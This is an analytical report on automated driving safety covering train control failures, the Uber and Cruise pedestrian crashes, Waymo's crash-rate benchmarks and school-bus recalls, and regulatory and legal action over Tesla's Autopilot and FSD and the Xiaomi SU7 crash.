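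False or missing information about the train or the track explains more of the accidents. In Yokohama the station computer had the wrong direction for the motors, and in Washington the system treated an occupied section as empty. The controllers in Kuala Lumpur thought the broken-down train was back under automatic control, and those in Tokyo didn't know that their train had derailed. In Taichung the train set off because the control system had no information about the crane. Shanghai probably belongs in this group too, since an overridden door can no longer show that someone is in the way, but Osaka is harder to classify.

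This description is broad and made in hindsight, so treating it as a law would be unwise, but it suggests a practical remedy: checking important information against a second, independent source. The Yokohama system needed to compare the intended direction with the motors' actual direction. The Washington system needed software to detect when a train disappeared between one section and the next, and investigators asked Metrorail to develop it. A driver can also act as a second source, and might well have stopped the Yokohama train. But the driver in Washington couldn't see the train ahead when hers began to accelerate, so she had only the faulty system to rely on.

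## Crashes, recalls and crash rates of robotaxis

Robotaxi companies test new cars with an employee behind the wheel who also watches the road. This safeguard failed on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road at night. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated test car.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 m away. The car was travelling at 44 mph and could have stopped in less than 40 m. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept switching. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the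 software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was moving into the car's path.

The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a crash was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause at this point because false alarms had been making the cars brake hard. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked immediately at the 7 m/s² assumed earlier for a robotaxi, it would have hit her at about 17 mph.

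The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving so the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The only remaining safeguard was the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking at a television show on her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, because people predictably stop paying attention to a machine that rarely needs intervention, and Uber had done little to address this. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one in late 2017. Its cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. Its automated driving division had no safety plan or dedicated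 safety manager. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for supervising the tests too loosely.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had sold the division by then.

The Uber case supports the worry about private incentives, since a second operator costs money and a car that repeatedly brakes for no reason looks unfinished. But Washington's publicly owned Metrorail also relied on a person to catch a failure that its managers should have prevented. Unlike Metrorail, Uber chose to remove safeguards it already had.

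### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a minor side impact so that it wouldn't block traffic. A human driver would very likely have known that somebody was under the car. The error resembles the one in Yokohama, where the equipment also responded as designed to false information.

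Cruise employees knew by the next morning, when they met officials, that one of the company's robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian. According to a law firm that Cruise commissioned, they planned to let a video show what had happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, also left it out. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators.

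California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later. Within a month it had recalled 950 cars and its chief executive had left, but it was not fined until much later.

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Conduct |
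|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report, which Cruise admitted |

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. The three penalties total $2.1 million, about 0.02% of that sum. No company of this size would change its behaviour to avoid fines that small. Losing the permit did far more damage, and California could take it away within three weeks.

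There had been earlier signs that Cruise was less safe than Waymo, its main competitor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile. The data covered about a million driverless miles or fewer for each company, and most of the crashes were minor, but the difference was visible in records that Cruise had to file.

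### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo now has far more data. The table covers 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026. Waymo publishes the reductions, and the numbers of crashes can be calculated from them.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

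Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 3 and 58, even though 3 is a small number. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo uses police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates to calculate how often human drivers would have crashed. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

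Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits a human driver after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but dividing crashes by miles would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous.

In the last step, Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It doesn't similarly adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfair to Waymo.

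Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than among human drivers, although with so few cases the true reduction could be as low as 39%. The largest difference was at intersections, where there were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

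The newer data has the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind by an inattentive driver.

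### Evidence from insurers

Insurance claims offer a way to check crash rates without relying on police reports. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. Liability claims also partly reflect fault, because a driver who is hit while waiting at a red light doesn't usually have to pay.

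The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better brakes and warning systems than older cars. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so modern equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage. But the injury result is based on only two claims, where human drivers would have had about 26, and Waymo helped with the study.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged which crashes would normally have led to a police report. By this standard Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities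 Dive. Injury crashes were 81% less common, almost exactly the reduction Waymo reports.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it covers about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have had only about two crashes, according to Collision Repair Mag.

### How much could the benchmark be wrong?

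Waymo's figures depend heavily on San Francisco. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two rates multiplied by the distance Waymo drove.

| Area | Rider-only miles, in millions | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 128 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 498 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 109 |
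| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 58 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 49 |

San Francisco accounts for 59% of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided, mainly because the benchmark crash rate for human drivers is more than three times as high there as in Phoenix. That benchmark may be right, since Waymo drives in dense parts of the city, but an error in it would greatly affect the total. The IIHS result of 35% suggests that San Francisco deserves a closer look, but IIHS included minor crashes and used older data, so its result doesn't contradict Waymo's 90% reduction there.

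Another criticism is that nobody inside an empty robotaxi can get hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more serious driverless crashes of all American companies. Somebody was hurt in 44% of those with a passenger aboard and 14% of those without one. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between robotaxi and human crashes.

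Waymo replies that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole reduction in injuries, though they could still explain some of it.

The next table shows how much these points matter. It removes the correction for unreported injuries, halves the San Francisco benchmark, and uses Jang's percentages to estimate how many injury crashes Waymo would have had with a passenger always aboard.

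| Assumption | Waymo injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported injuries | 183 | 696 | 74% |
| San Francisco benchmark halved | 183 | 747 | 76% |
| A passenger always aboard | 285 | 1,024 | 72% |
| All three changes | 285 | 508 | 44% |

The last row is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo, since people certainly leave some injury crashes unreported and nothing suggests that the San Francisco benchmark is twice what it should be. Waymo's cars still have a much lower crash rate in that row, so errors of this kind seem unlikely to reverse the result.

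The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so a robotaxi that beats it isn't necessarily safer than a careful person. Waymo uses a model of an attentive driver in its readiness tests, but it says nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel, so their real crash rate can't be calculated. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

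The figures also average over every software version since the service began, so a bad update could be on the road for months before it changed an average based on 271 million miles. The comparison leaves out any collision in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as one between two drivers swerving around it. Police records also leave out untouched human-driven cars, so the comparison is fair, but it would miss a problem specific to robotaxis.

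### How many miles would show a lower death rate?

Deaths are much harder to assess. Suppose a robotaxi were exactly as dangerous as the average American driver, at about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance that it would drive *m* miles without a death is e^(−rm), where *r* is the death rate per mile. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, the company has to drive far enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

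m = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published this calculation in 2016, when no company had driven anywhere near that distance. Each death increases the distance required.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The number of miles needed also depends on the human death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, a company with no deaths would need only 224 million miles.

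At least three fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo, all started by other road users. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

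Waymo's cars have caused no deaths, and in July 2026 the company passed 275 million miles, the distance needed for a comparison with the full human death rate. Comparing only the deaths Waymo caused with that rate is unfair, because the human rate includes people who died through somebody else's mistake. If about half of the deaths in crashes involving an average car are its own driver's fault, the appropriate human rate is half as high and the distance needed doubles to 550 million miles. Waymo had driven roughly 360 million by early December, assuming it kept up 4 million a week.

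The alternative is to count every fatal crash, whoever caused it. American fatal crashes involve an average of about 1.5 vehicles, so a typical vehicle would be involved in about 1.5 of them per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's 271 million miles that would be about four, and Waymo was involved in two. An ordinary fleet driving that far would be involved in two or fewer more than one time in five, so the difference could easily be luck. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways.

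Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate, and it agrees that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one. Instead, it cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its car in place of a driver. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo simulated its own product, and a simulation includes only the dangers that people put into it.

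The record on serious injuries is better evidence that robotaxis will also prevent deaths, because speeding and drunk driving cause many serious injuries and many deaths. However, Waymo's three serious-injury crashes probably include the fatal 2025 crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. The drop from 58 to 3 therefore comes almost entirely from injuries that people survive.

### Waymo and school buses

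Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anybody. For example, Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. American drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing the road.

After a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped correctly for a school bus and then drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account. The cars were supposed to avoid blocking buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and as a result it sometimes classified a stopped car as blocking the school bus. Waymo's earliest known case was on 22 September.

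NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a bus while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other cases. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and had installed it on the whole fleet by 17 November.

By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. One car passed a bus "while the student was still in the road", according to a letter from the district quoted in Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo declined because it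 believed the fix was sufficient.

Pausing during the school run would have reduced safety very little. Suppose Waymo drove 300,000 miles a week in Austin, a tenth of them during the school run. Based on Waymo's figures for the city, leaving that tenth to human drivers would have caused about one extra injury crash every 12 weeks. The company would also have lost fares and publicly admitted that its cars had a problem. Waymo's refusal to pause is better evidence of commercial pressure than anything in its published safety procedures.

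The recall Waymo filed on 10 December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Waymo had already updated every car, so the recall added the defect to the public record but led to no further changes to the cars.

The violations continued, and the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

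The November fix couldn't have prevented this incident, because the software stopped correctly and then followed bad advice from the person who answered its request for help. Five human drivers made the same mistake and passed the bus. But they each decided separately, whereas a flaw in how Waymo's cars ask for help, or in how the company trains the people who answer, could affect every car in the fleet.

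On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, and notes that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential.

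Without that total, it is impossible to tell how well the fix worked. The faulty software was on the road for about two months. If NHTSA counted incidents up to this autumn, the period after the fix included about eight months of school. Waymo's weekly mileage also doubled over the year, so the cars would have driven about six times as far on school days after the fix as before it. Even if 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the rate per mile would have fallen by 75%.

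Waymo's reply is also incomplete. A violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it and someone pursues it, and schools were closed for much of the summer. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so the company could settle the question by publishing how often they pass one illegally.

A Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing injuries that the company described to NHTSA as minor. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA is examining whether the car should have been going more slowly, given that it was outside an elementary school during drop-off.

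### Other recalls

Waymo's recalls also include several for hitting or failing to avoid obstacles.

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck, which was facing sideways behind a tow truck |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car drove into a utility pole in an alley |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove past stopped school buses |
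| June 2026 | Nearly 4,000 | Cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites |

*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports the last of these. The recall matters for the crash figures because closed ramps are a freeway problem, and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeway driving. Waymo began carrying the public on freeways only in late 2025.

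Recalls have covered more vehicles over time mostly because the fleet has grown and its cars share software. Cars with the same software can also make the same mistake. In the February 2024 case, two cars misjudged the same truck minutes apart, whereas a second human driver would probably have avoided it.

### Tesla and Apollo Go

Waymo is the only robotaxi company whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. IIHS also identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but couldn't calculate their crash rates because their mileage wasn't available (Carrier Management, 2026).

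Jang avoided this problem by comparing types of crashes, which doesn't require mileage. In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were about an eighth as likely to hit the vehicle ahead as to be hit from behind, while for human drivers the two are equally common. Excluding Waymo gave a similar but much less certain result. This is some evidence that other companies' cars also keep a safe distance, but it doesn't show how often they crash. The comparison ends in 2024, before Tesla's service existed.

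Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, over perhaps 800,000 miles. This crash rate is not directly comparable with the human injury rate, because companies have to report even very minor contact. Excluding crashes with pedestrians and riders of two-wheeled vehicles, 41% of the crashes Waymo reports changed neither vehicle's speed by even 1 mph.

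Injury counts would be more useful, but Tesla hadn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. According to Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin would be expected to have two or three injury crashes in 800,000 miles, with about a 7% chance of none. Even if Tesla had had no injury crashes, the result would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An employee was also aboard for nearly all of Tesla's miles, so they are weak evidence of how the software would drive alone.

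At Tesla's request, NHTSA withheld the descriptions of these crashes as confidential business information. Readers could see that a Tesla had hit something and how badly anyone was hurt, but not what the car had been doing. Tesla also did not publish a crash rate for the service with a matching human benchmark, or a running total of its rider-only miles. Its software has a much longer record in customers' cars, but a human supervises there as well.

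Baidu's Apollo Go is the closest to Waymo in distance driven. Its cars have covered 390 million km (about 242 million miles), including driving with a safety operator. A year earlier, Baidu said about 140 million of its 240 million km had been fully driverless. It also said its cars had averaged one airbag deployment every 10.1 million km, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate for airbags in its own cars is 0.05 per million miles, and its benchmark for human drivers is 1.06.

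If Baidu's figure is accurate, Apollo Go's cars have serious crashes far less often than American drivers. But traffic in Wuhan differs from traffic in Phoenix, and airbags in Apollo Go's cars may inflate at different crash speeds. Baidu hasn't published a list of crashes, a count of injuries or a benchmark for human drivers in the same Chinese cities. Serious mistakes become public mainly when somebody films them, as in August 2025, when an Apollo Go car in Chongqing drove into a construction pit with a passenger inside.

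China has no public equivalent of the American file of crash reports, so a researcher who doubts Baidu's airbag figure cannot check it.

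## Driver assistance sold to car owners

Most cars that can steer themselves belong to ordinary drivers. NHTSA (2026) is investigating about 3.2 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, while Waymo has fewer than 5,000 robotaxis. Tesla's older system, Autopilot, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. FSD also changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights.

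A customer who uses driver assistance is still the driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, an application to European regulators, states that the driver "retains full responsibility" for supervising the road, and courts and prosecutors usually start from the same position. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter and did not charge Tesla.

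| | Robotaxi | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides where and when the system drives? | The company | Mostly the customer |
| Who has to catch its mistakes? | The company's software and staff | The customer |
| Who usually pays after a crash? | The company and its insurer | The customer and their insurer, unless victims prove a defect |
| What does the company sell? | Rides | The car, or a subscription to the software |

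Suppose a system drives badly in fog. If a robotaxi company stops its cars in fog, it loses fares but avoids crashes it would have to pay for. If a carmaker blocks the system in fog, its subscription becomes less attractive, and most of the savings from avoided crashes go to customers, their insurers and the people who would have been hit.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises its review of 956 crashes. Investigators set aside about half of them, for example because another driver was at fault or the data was insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. Another 145 involved a loss of control on slippery roads, and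 in 111 the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could work out when the hazard came into view. In most of them, the driver had time to react.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
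| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

A car at 65 mph covers about 145 m in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 m to stop, so an attentive driver could have avoided many of these crashes by braking alone. But in 82% of the 135 crashes with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, which relied heavily on sensing a hand on the steering wheel. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. When a driver adjusted the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. Competing systems let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" also encouraged people to trust the system too much.

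The investigation did not establish whether Teslas crashed more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla mostly learned of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA therefore relied on the pattern of avoidable crashes rather than a crash rate.

Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023. According to Teslarati, the software update added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or near traffic signals, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not confine Autosteer to the highways it was meant for. The recall shows that Tesla could remotely change the conditions of use on every car, so it chose to leave those conditions to the customer.

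Part of the fix required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether the update worked, and listed 20 more crashes. Reuters (2026) reported that the query was still active in May 2026.

### Newer investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA is also examining two kinds of failure in FSD.

| | Poor visibility | Traffic violations |
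|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024, upgraded March 2026 | October 2025 |
| Cars covered | About 3.2 million | About 2.9 million |
| Reports | 9 crashes, with one death | 58 reports, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured |
| Alleged problem | FSD fails to notice that glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras | FSD runs red lights or enters lanes against the traffic |

The figures for traffic violations come from a Xinhua report reposted in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

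The visibility investigation is at the last stage before NHTSA either closes it or seeks a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and wrote software to detect when the cameras could not see well. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that software gave a warning either immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla began developing an improvement in June 2024, seven months after a fatal crash and one day after reporting it. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes.

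In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence. The request covers 15 marketing claims and a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which retells an Electrek report. A supervising driver depends on that warning, so making it less noticeable shifts more risk to the customer. In August NHTSA gave Tesla extra time for some answers.

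Fatal crashes have continued. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes one in New Jersey, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found others in federal filings. A report that the system was "engaged" is weak evidence that it caused the crash, because carmakers must report any crash that happens within 30 seconds of the system being on. In a 2026 crash that killed a woman in her Texas home, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

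### Benavides v. Tesla

A driver's foot on the accelerator was also central to the best-known lawsuit over Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

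Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault because he was speeding, distracted and pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot (Straight Arrow News, *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*). The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on a kind of road it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep drivers attentive. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reports that Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla repeatedly denied having some of the crash data, but an expert hired by the victims' lawyers recovered it. The judge later sanctioned Tesla over its conduct in the case.

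On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

| Damages | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Compensation for all the harm | 129.0 |
| McGee's share | 86.4 |
| Tesla's share | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | 200.0 |
| Tesla's total | 242.6 |

McGee had settled with the victims separately and was not a defendant at the trial, so he owes nothing under the verdict. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Stocktwits' *From $60M To $243M Penalty*.

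Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the victims' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). Judge Beth Bloom refused on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August.

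Tesla's supporters make two main arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. But a company can be grossly negligent even if the driver is more to blame for the crash. The judge told jurors that gross negligence meant "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives or safety (Hanson Bridgett, 2025).

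The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensation, Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. If it is based on the full $129 million, the punitive damages are already within the limit.

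Compensation alone would have made Tesla pay for only a third of the harm. Punitive damages raise its total to nearly twice the cost of the harm, which may partly make up for crashes where victims never sue. One verdict is weak evidence of what Tesla usually pays, however, because the company has settled several similar cases on undisclosed terms.

### The Xiaomi crash and China's response

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Most of the public timeline comes from Xiaomi. The car was driving itself at 116 km/h towards roadworks that closed its lane. It warned of an obstacle and began to slow down, and the driver took over about a second later. The car's last confirmed speed before it hit a concrete barrier was about 97 km/h.

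According to Xiaomi, the car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the warning. If it was two seconds, the barrier was about 60 m away at the warning, and the car needed about 74 m to stop even if the driver immediately braked at 7 m/s². If it was four seconds, the driver had about 1.4 seconds to understand the warning and reach full braking to stop in time. The warning came too late to save a driver who had not been watching the road, though an attentive driver might have seen the roadworks earlier. Xiaomi also said that the car's separate emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and barriers.

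At a meeting on 16 April, China's industry ministry told carmakers to test driver assistance thoroughly, state its limits and stop exaggerating what it could do. Reports of the meeting said that advertisements could no longer use terms such as "autonomous driving", and that companies could not use customers to test unfinished software or send out updates to these systems without approval. The ministry had already issued a notice tightening its supervision in February, so the crash added urgency to a policy already under way. In September the ministry published a draft mandatory standard that would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. That month Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to update their highway driver assistance.

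These measures address the weaknesses that NHTSA found in Autopilot. The customer still supervises the system, but the maker becomes responsible for describing it realistically and checking that the customer is paying attention.

### Tesla's published safety comparison

Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles of FSD driving in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. The company has claimed that FSD is about seven times safer than the average American driver, but the two sides of that comparison differ in several ways.

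| | Teslas using FSD | Tesla's "U.S. average" |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Mostly those that set off an airbag or similar device | Those in which a passenger vehicle was towed away |
| Average age of cars | 4.1 years for all Teslas | 12.8 years |
| Roads | 63% of miles on highways | All roads, with the highway rate estimated from Tesla's own fleet |
| Drivers | Tesla drivers, when they choose to use FSD | Everyone |

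Many cars need towing after a crash that doesn't set off an airbag. For Reuters, Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan compared only airbag crashes for both Teslas and other cars, which reduced Tesla's earlier claim of being ten times safer to about three times. Tesla's newer claim also compares different types of crash. The threefold figure still comes from comparing fairly new Teslas with much older cars that lack automatic braking and other safety features.

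*New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique by Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have modern safety features. This comparison reduces Tesla's advantage on highways from 5.9 times to 1.8 times. Tesla agrees that comparing its cars with one another is the most valid method. In its European application, Tesla reports that cars using FSD had 69% fewer major collisions on main roads, 50% fewer on busy urban streets and 40% fewer on local streets.

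These are large reductions, but drivers choose when to use FSD, and Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Suppose that a fifth of the miles on one type of road are five times as dangerous as the rest. If those dangerous miles make up only 5% of the miles driven with FSD, its crash rate will be a third lower than the average for that type of road, even if it has no effect on safety.

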